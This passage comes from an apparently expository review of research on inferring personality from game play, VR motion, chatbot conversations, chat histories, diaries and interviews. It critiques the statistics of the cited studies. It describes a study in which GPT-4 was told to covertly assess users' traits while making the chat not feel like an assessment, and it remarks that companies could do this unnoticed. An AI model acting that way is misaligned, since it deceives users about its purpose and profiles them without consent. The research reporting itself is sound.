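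Two other teams studied sequences of actions in the same modified game. Habibi and colleagues report that Bunian and colleagues, who used a hidden Markov model in 2017, found conscientiousness the easiest trait to predict. Chen and colleagues searched for short runs of actions shared by many players. Their model was right 52% of the time for agreeableness, 48% for openness and between 26% and 29% for the other three traits. Its results for personality deserve little weight, because it was right about gender only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss between two options.

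### What thousands of players show

Chance findings are less of a problem in larger samples. For *PsyOps* (2013), Tekofsky, Spronck and colleagues recruited 13,376 players of the online shooter Battlefield 3, who took a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and gave access to their game statistics. After filtering, 6,373 remained. The researchers combined the statistics into 173 variables describing how each person played, such as use of particular weapons and vehicles.

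| Game | Players analysed | Tests | Hits | Hits expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neverwinter Nights | 44 | 1,375 | 189 | About 137 |
| Fallout 3 | 36 | 960 | 101 | About 96 |
| Battlefield 3 | 6,373 | 865 | 311 | About 43 |

The Battlefield correlations are clearly not all flukes, but they are tiny. With 6,373 people, even a correlation of .025 is statistically significant, and only four of the 865 correlations were above .1. If we knew only one variable about a player, and it had a correlation of .1 with a trait, we would place them on the correct side of the average for that trait only about 53% of the time.

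Small studies can't show links this weak. With 44 players, a true correlation of .05 either goes undetected or, by chance, comes out above .25 and looks strong. That's why the correlations in the role-playing studies are several times larger than those in Battlefield. The difference isn't evidence that role-playing games reveal more.

Combining the variables would not help much. If each of the 173 variables correlated .05 with a trait and .10 with each of the others, their total would correlate about .15 with the trait, by the formula for adding up acts. Game statistics probably correlate with each other more strongly than that, since a player who shoots well will do well on dozens of them, and that would lower the total's correlation with the trait.

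Studies of World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game, add less than their fame suggests. Yee and colleagues (2011) used regression on the logs of 1,040 players, with features such as the number of kills and the role played. Habibi and colleagues object that these were the features already found to correlate best with personality, which tends to make a model look better than it would on new players. Another study surveyed 205 players and found strong links between personality and play, but it relied on players' descriptions of their own play. Players who see themselves as friendly may report both a friendly personality and friendly play, even if their logs would show otherwise.

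### Age, skill, genre and role-play

Play and personality may be correlated largely because both vary with age. In Battlefield 3, age was correlated with 151 of the 173 variables, in some cases above .30, which is far stronger than any link with a trait. Older players were slower, played for longer and performed worse. Age was also correlated with all five traits, at .07 to .20. If a trait correlates .20 with age and speed of play correlates −.30 with age, the trait and speed will correlate −.06 through age alone. That is as large as most of the links Tekofsky and colleagues found. One of their three main themes was that conscientious players act more slowly. They also found that older players were more conscientious, so age could explain much of that link.

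Slow players may well be more conscientious on average, and a company that only wants a prediction doesn't need to know why. But a company that already knows its players' ages would learn little more about their conscientiousness from their speed.

Differences in skill can also be mistaken for differences in personality. In both Neverwinter Nights and Fallout 3, people high in neuroticism took longer to finish, but they may have been more cautious or had less practice with games. Spronck and colleagues recruited only people new to Fallout 3, which controlled for knowledge of that game but not for experience with similar ones.

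The same trait can also show up differently from one game to the next. People high in openness moved around less in Neverwinter Nights and more in Fallout 3. Spronck and colleagues say this is because open people explore quickly. That may be right, but a model trained on Neverwinter Nights to treat movement as a sign of low openness would misjudge Fallout 3 players. Facebook Likes and phone calls mean roughly the same thing for everyone who uses the service, whereas each new game needs its own set of players with questionnaire scores.

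In team games, much of what people do also depends on the role they have taken on. In League of Legends, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one of many characters, called champions. *Personality and Behavior in Role-based Online Games* (Wang, Sapienza and colleagues, 2019) combined 811 players' scores on a ten-question Big Five test with their match records from the game's maker. Champions with high damage ratings were associated with more kills and fewer assists. A high kill count may therefore reflect the champion more than the person, who may have picked it because the team needed it or because it was easy to win with. For 17% of players, none of their three favourite champions was among the three they were best at.

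Wang and colleagues controlled for gender, age and region, and found only weak links between personality and play across all 811 players. They found stronger links when, for each trait, they kept only people who scored in the top or bottom quarter and had spent more than two minutes on the personality questions. The average time was 50 seconds, with a standard deviation of 25, so this must have removed most of the sample. Some of the results are hard to believe. One fitted weight implies that going from the fewest kills to the most, with everything else equal, adds 17 points to a person's extraversion on a seven-point scale. The weak links in the full sample are more credible.

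Another objection is that players are pretending, since a gentle person may enjoy playing a villain for an evening. Spronck and colleagues reply that personality still shapes the pretence, because someone who swears at a game character may never swear at a colleague but evidently finds it fun, or harmless in that setting. This seems right, but it isn't enough for prediction. If gentle people choose the villain for a change and harsh people choose it because it suits them, their game logs will look the same.

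### Games built to measure traits

Designers of game-based assessments can avoid some of these problems by putting every player in the same situation, offering responses that are equally easy to carry out, and making sure that none of them is the best way to win.

*PersonalityScanner* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual reality simulation in which the player is a new employee who has to tidy their desk on the first day. The program occasionally disturbs the things on the desk without warning. The researchers observed that conscientious people tended to tidy up again, while people who were only pretending to be conscientious tended to give up.

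Theory-driven designers decide in advance what such a scene should measure and how. They might give a player one point for conscientiousness each time the player tidies the desk. Data-driven designers would record everything that happens at the desk, including pauses, hand speed and the order in which the player picks things up, and use a computer to find which of these predict questionnaire scores. A theory-driven score is easy to explain, but it leaves out anything the designers didn't think of. A data-driven score can pick up unexpected signs of a trait, but it can also pick up chance patterns like those that made the Fallout 3 results look perfect.

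Many designs combine theory-driven and data-driven methods. In *A Gamified Assessment Tool for Antisocial Personality Traits* (2025), Tang, Xu and colleagues measured seven traits from the American psychiatric diagnostic manual, such as deceitfulness and callousness. They interviewed nine professionals about bad behaviour at work, condensed the stories into 24 typical behaviours, and wrote a text game with ten office scenes and 34 questions. In a scene called "Altering parameters", for example, obeying a superior too readily or falsifying information for personal gain counts as evidence of risk taking and deceitfulness. This part of the design is theory-driven, but the scoring is data-driven. They trained a neural network to turn the sequence of answers into trait scores, using 286 people's questionnaire results.

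The network's scores correlated .85 with the questionnaire, which seems too high. When ten people played again a month later, their two sets of scores agreed at .78, and the questionnaire's reliability is about .92. Two measures with those reliabilities shouldn't correlate much above .84, the square root of .78 × .92. Ten people are too few to estimate the .78 precisely, so this doesn't prove a mistake, but .85 is best treated as an upper limit.

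Tang and colleagues also tested whether such games are harder to fake than questionnaires, which is their main selling point. They gave 148 people both the game and the questionnaire, and offered some of them more money for "rational" results. The money lowered antisocial scores on the questionnaire from 2.20 to 2.07 and made no detectable difference to the game scores. This is encouraging, especially for employers who screen applicants with games, but the effect on the questionnaire was small. Job applicants also have much more at stake than a bonus payment, and more time to find out what the game measures.

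### How well do these games agree with questionnaires?

In *Convergent Validity of Game-Based Assessment*, Fadillah, Hidayat and Santoso (2025) pooled 18 studies from 13 articles that compared scores from game-based assessments with self-report scores. They report an average correlation of .516, but that figure comes from a column of Fisher's Z values, which are correlations stretched at the upper end to make them easier to average. Converted back, it is a correlation of about .47, with a margin of error from .37 to .57.

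That average correlation is higher than the roughly .3 to .4 that researchers get from Facebook or phones, and far above the figure for Battlefield. But individual studies range from .10 to .80, and nearly all of that variation reflects real differences between studies. Based on the spread that Fadillah and colleagues report, a new game's correlation with a questionnaire could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to .79.

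The choice between theory-driven and data-driven design doesn't explain the spread. The two kinds of game did about equally well on average, and the three data-driven studies came out at .78, .70 and .10. Study size may matter more. The five studies with over 300 people averaged about .33, and the smaller ones a little over .5, though Fadillah and colleagues found that this difference could be due to chance (p = .11). Their statistical tests showed no clear sign that disappointing studies had gone unpublished, but with only 18 studies, such tests would miss all but a strong bias. Given what happened with games made for entertainment, .33 seems the safer guess for a new game, at least until its makers have tested it on a large group.

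Fadillah and colleagues also warn about circular validation. Researchers check a new game against a questionnaire, which other researchers checked against an earlier questionnaire, and so on, without anyone establishing that these tests measure the trait itself. This is a particular problem for game-based assessment because its supporters say that games are better than questionnaires, on which people flatter themselves. If they are right, a good game should sometimes disagree with questionnaires, so a high correlation is not purely a good sign.

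A choice inside a game can also work like a questionnaire item. For example, a player who arrives at a party might choose between introducing themselves to strangers and standing by the wall. This is very close to asking "Are you outgoing?", so the answers will agree with a questionnaire for the same reason that two questionnaires agree. Four of the 18 studies report correlations of .78 to .80 between game and questionnaire scores. That is about the correlation between people's BFI-2 scores taken eight weeks apart, and well above the .56 between people's own ratings and those of someone close to them. A game that measured a trait in a different way would be unlikely to correlate that highly with a questionnaire.

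The meta-analysis offers only mixed support for this suspicion. Correlations averaged about .53 for traditional tests with game elements added and about .40 for games in which the play itself is the measure, a difference that could again be chance (p = .17). But Landers and Collmus's study, which most literally turned a personality questionnaire into a story, had one of the lowest correlations, at .16. Rewriting a question as a scene evidently changes how people respond to it.

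A better test would compare game scores with something other than a questionnaire, such as ratings by friends or, as Fadillah and colleagues recommend, records of later behaviour at work.

### Characters that hold a conversation

In most of these games, players talk by picking a line from a menu, but characters that run on a language model let them say whatever they like. PersonalityScanner, an early game with such characters, is set on an imaginary first day at work. The player rides a lift with unfamiliar co-workers, tidies the desk and gives a short welcome speech, with about ten minutes for each. The co-workers make eye contact, answer questions and chat with one another. Zhang and colleagues recorded data from 150 players, including their speech, faces, eye movements and posture.

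A model that used all the recordings was right 69% of the time on average, apparently in classifying people as high or low on each trait, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was most accurate for extraversion (76%) and least accurate for neuroticism (61%). Its average squared error was 0.85. If the researchers standardized the trait scores, so that giving everyone the average score would produce an error of 1, the model explained about 15% of the differences between people. That corresponds to a correlation of about .39, roughly the same as for predictions from Facebook posts.

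The personality scores used as the standard are a problem here too. Three psychologists watched each session and revised the person's questionnaire scores where they disagreed with the results. The model was trained to predict the revised scores, so it was partly predicting the psychologists' impressions of the session. The researchers also cut the recordings into ten-second clips before dividing them into training and test sets. If clips of the same person ended up in both, the model could have recognised people instead of inferring their personality from how they played.

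Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so characters built today could hold much longer and more natural conversations. This would give players more chances to reveal their personalities. But each player would have a different conversation, so sessions would be less alike, and researchers would lose some of the control that makes a purpose-built game better than Battlefield.

### What movement in virtual reality adds

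A virtual reality headset has to track the player's body to work. According to *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023), a typical system records the position and rotation of the head and both hands as 18 numbers, between 60 and 144 times a second. That makes at least 3.9 million numbers an hour. The data is distinctive enough that the study identified over 55,000 players of Beat Saber, a game in which people slice flying blocks in time to music, with 94.3% accuracy.

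Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, tested whether movement also reveals what someone is like. They surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players and downloaded up to 100 recordings of each person's play from a public leaderboard. For each of 50 characteristics, they trained a model to sort people into two groups. They tested it on other people, half from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

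Accuracy was 87% for height, 78% for age, 69% for income, 64% for substance use and 58% for political orientation. Some of these tasks were easier than they sound, because for measurements such as height the researchers usually left out people in the middle of the range. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the results, as it could for the role-playing studies. Fifty tests at p < .05 should give two or three false positives, and Nair and colleagues found 41 significant results, 33 of them with p < .01. Political orientation was the weakest of the 41 (p = .044), so it is the most likely to be a false positive.

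More play also improved accuracy. The model inferred income with only 55% accuracy from a single recording, but averaging its judgements over 100 recordings raised that to 69%. Wealth itself probably doesn't change how someone swings a sabre. Nair and colleagues suggest that the model can probably infer some characteristics, such as marital status and employment, only because they correlate with age, and the same may well be true of income.

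None of the 50 characteristics was a personality trait, and most research on headset data has studied other things too. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 62 papers on what an outsider could learn from people's movements in virtual and augmented reality. Forty-nine were about recognising who someone is, eight about demographic facts such as age, eight about health, seven about mental and emotional states, and three about behaviour, intentions or preferences. Some papers covered more than one of these. Twenty-eight of the 62 involved eye movement, which newer headsets track along with pupil size and blinking.

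Ibragimov and colleagues point out that a model trained to recognise people can often learn to predict something else if researchers swap its training labels. So anyone with questionnaire scores for enough headset users could try to predict personality. PersonalityScanner gives a first hint of what they would find. Predictions from posture alone were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and those from facial movement alone 56%. The sound and content of speech together reached 63%. Adding posture raised this to 65%, and adding faces to 67%. The remaining gain came from how people interacted with the objects and characters around them. Movement seems to add only a little to what speech reveals, and the posture data came from a depth camera that captured the whole body, which an ordinary headset doesn't.

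Headsets may be better at detecting passing states. In *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2025), Wen and Miller recorded people making a series of decisions and labelled when they seemed confused, hesitant or ready. Models given only the head and hand movements detected these states about as well as human observers did. Someone who hesitates over most decisions across many sessions is probably showing a trait, and a headset would have the movement data from every session.

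## What can a chatbot infer from conversations?

Likes, phone logs and game telemetry only record what a person happened to do. If someone's posts contain nothing about whether they finish what they start, for example, a model can't infer it from them. A chatbot can ask about it, follow up a vague answer, and move to another trait once it has enough information on the last one.

Some questions reveal more than others. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, wrote 20 questions that reveal traits without mentioning personality. Their chatbot assesses conscientiousness by asking what important thing the person had to get done that week and how it went. For extraversion, it asks whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The researchers preferred questions about particular events and routines because people give vague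 answers to general questions and describe an idealised version of themselves in response to hypothetical ones. "How do you typically spend your Saturday morning?" therefore works better than a question about free time.

### Covert assessment

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) measured how much asking questions helps a chatbot infer personality. They recruited 600 Americans online, and 566 remained in the final sample. Each person exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4, knowing that it was an AI but not what the study was about, and then filled in the BFI-2 personality questionnaire.

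The researchers gave the chatbot one of three instructions. As a covert assessor, it had to hold a natural conversation while rating the user's Big Five traits and "make sure it does not feel like an assessment". As an acquaintance, it had to get to know the user as if meeting them for the first time. As an assistant, it got only the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", which is close to how ChatGPT behaves by default. Half of the users had to chat as they would with someone they had just met, and the other half could use the bot however they normally would. This made six groups of about 94 people.

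GPT-4 then read each transcript and rated the user from 1 to 5 on every trait. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They used the same procedure for all six groups, so the differences in accuracy must come from what the conversations contained. The table gives the average correlation with the questionnaire across the five traits. The last column gives the percentage of people a correlation of that size would place on the correct side of the average. Guessing would place 50% correctly.

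| Chatbot | r, users chatting naturally | r, users free to do anything | r, both | Correct side of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert assessor | .44 | .45 | .44 | 65% |
| Acquaintance | .25 | .19 | .22 | 57% |
| Assistant | .13 | .11 | .12 | 54% |

The bot's task made a large difference, while the users' task had no significant effect. The covert assessor's .44 is well above the .29 that Peters and Matz got by giving GPT models 200 Facebook posts per person, but below .56, the average agreement between people's BFI-2 scores and ratings by someone close to them.

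Asking questions seems to help most with traits that people don't show openly. Phone logs could not predict overall neuroticism and Facebook posts reached .31, but the covert assessor averaged .55. It did about as well on extraversion (.54) and worse on openness (.41), agreeableness (.36) and conscientiousness (.35). This ranking is rough because groups of 94 people give imprecise results. Agreeableness, for example, was .47 in one group and .25 in the other.

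The scores were much better at ranking people than at placing them on the scale. Across all the conversations, GPT-4's ratings on the 1-to-5 scale averaged about 0.4 points too low for openness, 1.2 for extraversion and 1.6 for neuroticism. A constant error like this does not affect a correlation. The model may give low scores when it has little evidence of a trait, as happened in the audit that used students' introductions. A company with questionnaire scores for some users could correct the average error, but one without them could not tell users how extraverted they are.

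People filled in the questionnaire straight after the chat, which may also have inflated the .44 a little. Someone who has just told a chatbot that parties wear them out may rate themselves as more introverted than they otherwise would.

Most users did not seem to mind the covert assessor's questions. They rated its conversations 5.9 out of 7 for pleasantness when chatting naturally and 5.6 when free to do anything, compared with 6.2 and 5.8 for the acquaintance bot and 5.6 and 5.5 for the assistant. Peters and colleagues conclude that there is no stark trade-off between accuracy and user experience. That is broadly right, but among people chatting naturally, the covert assessor scored slightly lower than the acquaintance bot on all six ratings, including the quality of its questions (5.9 against 6.3). A company that wanted its users' trait scores could have its chatbot steer conversations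 to reveal them with little harm to the user experience, and users would have little reason to notice.

### Asking openly

Matšenas and colleagues did not hide the purpose of their experiment in Tartu. Thirty-three people held 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one for each question, and then filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. A separate model read all 20 transcripts and scored the traits. The correlations with the questionnaire ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion and averaged .46, about the same as for the covert assessor. With 33 people, the margin of error for a correlation of .46 runs from about .14 to .69.

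Matšenas and colleagues also describe the two methods as equivalent for openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism because the average scores did not differ significantly. This is not evidence of equivalence, because two methods can give a group the same average while disagreeing about nearly everyone in it. A small sample will also miss many real differences, as the researchers acknowledge.

Participants rated the chatbot's profile of them as highly as the questionnaire's, at about 4 out of 5. The two sets of scores correlated only moderately, so some people must have rated quite different descriptions of themselves as accurate. Users' satisfaction with a profile is therefore a poor test of its accuracy.

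### Ordinary ChatGPT histories

Fifteen messages to a helpful assistant revealed very little, but Peters and colleagues suspected that people who turn to a chatbot out of real need would reveal more. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected the real ChatGPT logs of 668 people, 62,090 chats in total, or about 93 per person. The participants lived in the United States and Britain and also took a standard personality test (Desmarais, 2026, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*).

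The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort people into one of three classes on each trait. It did better than random guessing in multiple cases, but not all. Their leading example is extraversion, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline when the model read chats about relationships and personal reflection.

A 44% gain means that accuracy was 1.44 times what it would have been without the chats, not that the model was right 44% of the time or that accuracy rose by 44 percentage points. Suppose the three classes are low, medium and high, with a third of people in each. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and a 44% gain would bring that to 48%, so the model would still misplace more than half of the people. An accuracy of 48% across three equal groups corresponds to a correlation of roughly .45, about what the covert assessor achieved by asking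 questions.

An accuracy figure for three classes means little without the baseline, because the classes may be unequal in size. Desmarais reports accuracy of up to 61%, with the best results for agreeableness and emotional stability and the worst for conscientiousness. If 55% of people were in the same class on a trait, a program that always named that class would be right 55% of the time, and 61% accuracy would be a relative improvement of only 11%.

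Longer chat histories gave better predictions, as one would expect if each chat adds a little evidence, and the topic of the chats mattered too. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to fix spreadsheets reveals little about how outgoing they are, whereas someone who asks about a quarrel with a friend describes their social life in detail, even if the chatbot has no covert instruction to draw it out. Cögendez and colleagues consider the risk to any one individual quite small but worry about large-scale use, such as manipulation campaigns. This seems a fair reading of the results, because a model that is wrong about half of the people can still make a campaign of a million messages more effective overall.

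### Diaries and streams of thought

People can also reveal their personality in a monologue. For *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) recorded people saying whatever came into their heads or keeping short daily video diaries. They gave the transcripts to seven commercial language models that had not been trained for the task. The models' scores agreed with self-report scores about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks, such as the agreement between how people rate themselves and how others rate them. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

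Averaging the seven models' scores gave the best agreement with self-reports. The formula for adding up acts shows why. If each model's score correlates .35 with the self-report score and any two models correlate .60 with each other, the average of seven correlates .43 with the self-report score. Adding more models could raise this to at most .45, but running seven models instead of one costs almost nothing.

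*Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, says the AI scores often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did. It later adds that the study did not test how AI compares with the judgement of friends or family. Both statements can be true if the ratings from friends and family came from other studies of other people. Nobody asked these participants' friends to rate them, so the result does not show that a chatbot knows someone better than their friends do. The samples were also small, with a little more than 160 people in total.

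A follow-up on the diary sample gives a better idea of how little text the models need. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) studied 108 people who had described the most significant event of their day in one-minute videos. Participants were asked what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Each person made about 15 videos averaging 120 words, which gave the models roughly 1,800 words per person. Six models rated each diary entry, with instructions to answer as if they were the participant.

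This time the models rated signs of mental illness instead of the Big Five. Their ratings correlated .42 on average with people's self-ratings, and most strongly (.61) for negative emotions such as worry, which are close to neuroticism. The models also tracked day-to-day changes within a person, but less well (.28). People rated themselves on the same days they recorded the diaries, so part of the .42 may reflect how they felt that fortnight rather than a lasting trait.

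### Interviews

Language models have done much worse on interviews. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) used interviews with 555 Americans about stressful or changing times in their lives. Of these people, 518 had complete scores on the BFI-10, a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Four models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini, rated the transcripts without any training for the task. The highest correlation between their trait ratings and the questionnaire scores was .25, for conscientiousness. When the models instead estimated people's answers to single questionnaire items, the correlations ranged from −.18 to .27.

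When GPT-4.1 mini rated the same 50 people three times, its scores agreed almost perfectly for conscientiousness and closely for the other traits, so it was making the same mistakes each time. The models rated far too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious, the opposite of GPT-4's error in the chatbot experiment. Correlations were below .06 for most traits when the models read only the first 100 words of an interview, and rose to as much as .22 with the first 1,000 words. Full interviews did no better.

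One participant had a very social week, with recruitment events, group activities and time with friends, and the model rated their extraversion at 4.5, although their own score was 2.0. The model had treated an unusual week as typical. Zhu and colleagues think that confusing passing states with lasting traits in this way partly explains the poor results and limits any inference from a single interview.

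The poor results may also be due to how the researchers prepared the transcripts. They removed punctuation and "stopwords", common words that some text-analysis software discards. The standard English list for the software they used includes "I", "we" and "not". Removing those words would make "I enjoyed the party" and "I did not enjoy the party" nearly identical. This can't be the main reason, though, because when the team later used transcripts in conversational form, GPT-5 mini still reached only .16 at best.

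That later attempt was part of a broader comparison. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, also trained models on 80% of the 518 interviews and tested them on the other 20%. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini did far better than any model without training. The researchers trained it twice with the same settings, and got these correlations:

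| Trait | GPT-5 mini, no training | GPT-4.1 mini, trained (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −.03 | −.09, −.14 |
| Conscientiousness | .16 | .69, .72 |
| Extraversion | −.09 | .39, .17 |
| Agreeableness | .07 | .63, .63 |
| Neuroticism | −.03 | .42, .40 |

The correlation of .72 for conscientiousness, based on about 3,000 words per person, would be one of the highest reported for inferring a Big Five trait from text, but there is reason to doubt that it reflects personality. The participants came from five studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had suffered injuries or trauma, students and other local adults. Each study asked different questions, so a transcript usually reveals which group the person belongs to. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a model can do well by identifying the group, without detecting differences between people within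 it.

This could have a large effect. Self-report scores for conscientiousness had a standard deviation of 1.30, which is wide for a five-point scale. If half the people averaged 1.5 points higher than the other half, predictions based only on which half someone was in would reach a correlation of .58 (half the gap, 0.75, divided by 1.30).

The results with less training data also suggest that the models learned differences between groups. A simpler model, a regression on text embeddings, predicted conscientiousness at .58 after training on only 82 people and at .48 after training on 414. Models normally need data from thousands of people to learn subtle signs of personality in language, but 82 may be enough to learn how a few groups differ. The researchers suggest that the regression's settings may partly explain the results, and they warn that results from pooled groups may not apply to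 any one population. Testing the models within each group would show how well they distinguish individuals.

### Why diaries worked better than interviews

Wright and colleagues found that untrained models could match established benchmarks, but Zhu and colleagues found them close to useless. *From direct scoring to cue integration*, a study of spoken answers to pictures, draws on earlier reviews to list factors that affect such results, including the source text, the measure used to judge accuracy and how visible the trait is. The diary and interview studies differ in the first two factors and in how they prompted the models.

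The interviews were longer than a fortnight of diaries, so length does not explain the gap. Content probably matters more. The diaries covered about 15 different days, so one unusual day had little influence, and each entry described how the person behaved and felt. The interviewers saw each person once and asked mostly about difficult events, such as a frightening fire, which almost anyone would sound anxious describing. Zhu and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to the material, contrasting their structured questions with Wright's unconstrained narratives.

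The chatbot experiment supports this explanation. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reached .44 from 15 messages per person when it could choose questions aimed at the Big Five. GPT-5 mini, released two years later, could infer almost nothing from 3,000 words of answers to questions chosen for another purpose. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and larger ones might do better, but newer models can't recover information that the interviewer never asked for.

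The prompts may account for some of the difference. Wright's team had seven models answer personality questions as each person would and averaged the results, while Zhu's mostly asked single models for trait scores. The gain is probably modest, because Zhu's models did no better when they filled in the BFI-10 item by item, and asking them to reason step by step made little difference. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, which used a large sample of written answers, found that untrained models did worst and that agreement with self-reports rose with more customisation. This fits Zhu's ranking of methods but not the size of the gap.

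The interview results are also low partly because the personality questionnaire was unreliable. With only two items per trait, the BFI-10 had an alpha of .43 for openness and .69 for conscientiousness in Zhu's sample, compared with .83 or higher for the full BFI-2. An unreliable questionnaire lowers every correlation with it by a factor of about the square root of its reliability. A model whose scores correlated .40 with a perfect measure of openness would reach only .40 × √.43 = .26 against this one, and the same model would reach .33 for conscientiousness. This loss is substantial, but it can't reduce a good prediction to a correlation of zero, so most of the disagreement must come from the material and the prompting. The material seems the more likely main cause.

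A correlation of about .4 seems realistic when a person talks freely about many ordinary days, or when a chatbot asks suitable questions. For a single conversation about something else, .1 to .2 is a better guess.

### Chatbots that adapt to the user

A chatbot that has estimated a user's personality can change its manner to suit them. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) describes a prototype that does this during a conversation. A state machine is a set of states with rules for switching between them, so the chatbot might move between a warm state and a businesslike one as the user's messages change. The prototype places people on scales of agency (roughly assertiveness) and communion (roughly warmth), which come from research on how people relate to each other, rather than on the Big Five.

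Its builders compared several language models at judging these scales from short stretches of dialogue. The best model for agency, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, picked the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini was the best for communion, at 29% and 73%. Neither model was good at both scales, and GPT-4.1 mini picked the exact agency level only 7% to 10% of the time. In a separate trial, people talked to the prototype and judged whether its changes of manner were plausible. These results show that such a system can run, but they don't establish that it judges people accurately.

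Rough estimates may be good enough for choosing a tone, where an error of one level does little harm. Unlike a system working from a fixed record, a chatbot can also correct its estimate as the conversation continues. If it takes a hesitant user for an assertive one, the user's next few replies should reveal the mistake.

Adapting can also hide errors. If a chatbot infers from two short messages that a user is reserved, it might stop asking about friends and plans. If the user then doesn't mention them, the transcript looks like that of a reserved person. The chatbot becomes more confident in its estimate, but the estimate is no more accurate, because the chatbot's own choice of questions influenced the evidence. An assistant that occasionally asked everyone the same few questions would avoid this problem, but would seem less well adapted.

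### What a personalised agent gives away

Many people now use agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a table or answering emails. If an agent learns its user's personality from their conversations and tailors its choices to suit, those choices become a digital footprint. The people and companies the agent deals with can then infer the user's personality from its choices without seeing the conversations.

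In an invented example, a third of an agent's users are introverts, and the agent requests a quiet table for 80% of the introverts and 30% of everyone else. Of every 300 users, it would request one for 80 of the 100 introverts and 60 of the 200 others. A restaurant that knows these rates can infer from one request that the customer has a 57% chance of being an introvert (80 out of 140), up from 33%.

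Three such requests would raise the chance to 90% if the agent decided afresh each time. If it applies a fixed profile, it will ask for a quiet table every time, so the later requests add no information and the chance stays at 57%. Real agents probably fall between these cases. An observer would learn more from different kinds of requests than from the same request repeated.

An observer can learn more about a user from an agent's negotiations than from its bookings. An agent that knows its user dislikes conflict might accept a seller's second offer, while another user's agent would hold out for a fourth. A seller's software that deals with the same agent repeatedly could make a few low offers to learn how soon it gives in. Like the covert assessor, the seller would be asking questions to study the answers, but the person it is learning about would not be in the conversation.

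## How accurate are the predictions, and for whom?

Published correlations between inferred traits and self-report scores range from below zero to above .7, so a single study is a poor guide to how well these methods work. Meta-analyses are a better guide because they average the results of many studies. They find typical correlations of about .2 to .4, depending on the trait and the data.

### What the meta-analyses found

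*Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) combined studies of several social networks. The average correlation between digital footprints and self-report scores ranged from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. The calculation left out at least eight of the 24 suitable papers because they used the same data as others. Some of the remaining papers only linked single measures of online activity to a trait, without building a predictive model.

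*Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) updated this work for Facebook alone and kept only studies with predictive models. Its method allowed for overlapping data, so it could include the papers that the earlier analysis had dropped. The average of 107 correlations from 23 studies was .34, with a margin of error from .26 to .43. About 89% of the variation in the results lay between studies and only 11% between predictions within the same study, so the results depended far more on the study than on the trait being predicted.

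Seventeen of the 23 studies used data from myPersonality, so the .34 mostly describes the users of one app that closed in 2012.

*Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) pooled 21 studies. Extraversion was again predicted most accurately, and the other four traits much less accurately.

| Data | Studies | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
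|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (2020) | 23 | .38 | .34 | .39 | .28 | .33 |
| Smartphones (2023) | 21 | .25 | .23 | .35 | .24 | .24 |

The phone averages are less reliable than the Facebook ones. Only four of the 21 studies supplied a correlation from a predictive model. For the other 17, Marengo and colleagues used the strongest correlation between a trait and any single feature, such as the number of calls. This can understate what a full model would achieve, but in a small study it is more likely to overstate it because, as in the small game studies, luck alone can produce strong correlations. With 50 people and 20 features unrelated to extraversion, the strongest correlation will still average about .3, which is higher than the phone average for four of the five traits.

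The phone studies had between 32 and 2,418 participants, and the smaller ones tended to report larger correlations, which Marengo and colleagues interpreted as a sign of publication bias. For agreeableness and neuroticism, the pattern remained after they removed the outliers. The careful German study by Stachl and colleagues found only .05 for agreeableness and .11 for neuroticism, so the .24 for these two traits is probably too high. The .35 for extraversion looks sound, since the German study found .37.

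The broadest review, *Digital data and personality* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2024), covers 42 studies of computer prediction, whose 534 correlations average .30. Language models that have not been trained for the task perform about as well on text. Matšenas and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-4 inferred the Big Five from written text with correlations of about .25 to .40. A chatbot that asks its own questions can do somewhat better.

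*The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, by Perla, Maran and colleagues, gives the lowest estimate, about 5% of variance explained, which corresponds to a correlation of .22. It seems reasonable to treat .34 as the figure for a good model on rich Facebook data and .22 for a more ordinary case.

### What a correlation of .34 means

A correlation of .34 explains 12% of the variation between people, and one of .22 explains 5%.

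Pick two users at random and ask the model which of them is more extraverted. If the scores follow bell curves, the chance that it agrees with the questionnaire is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

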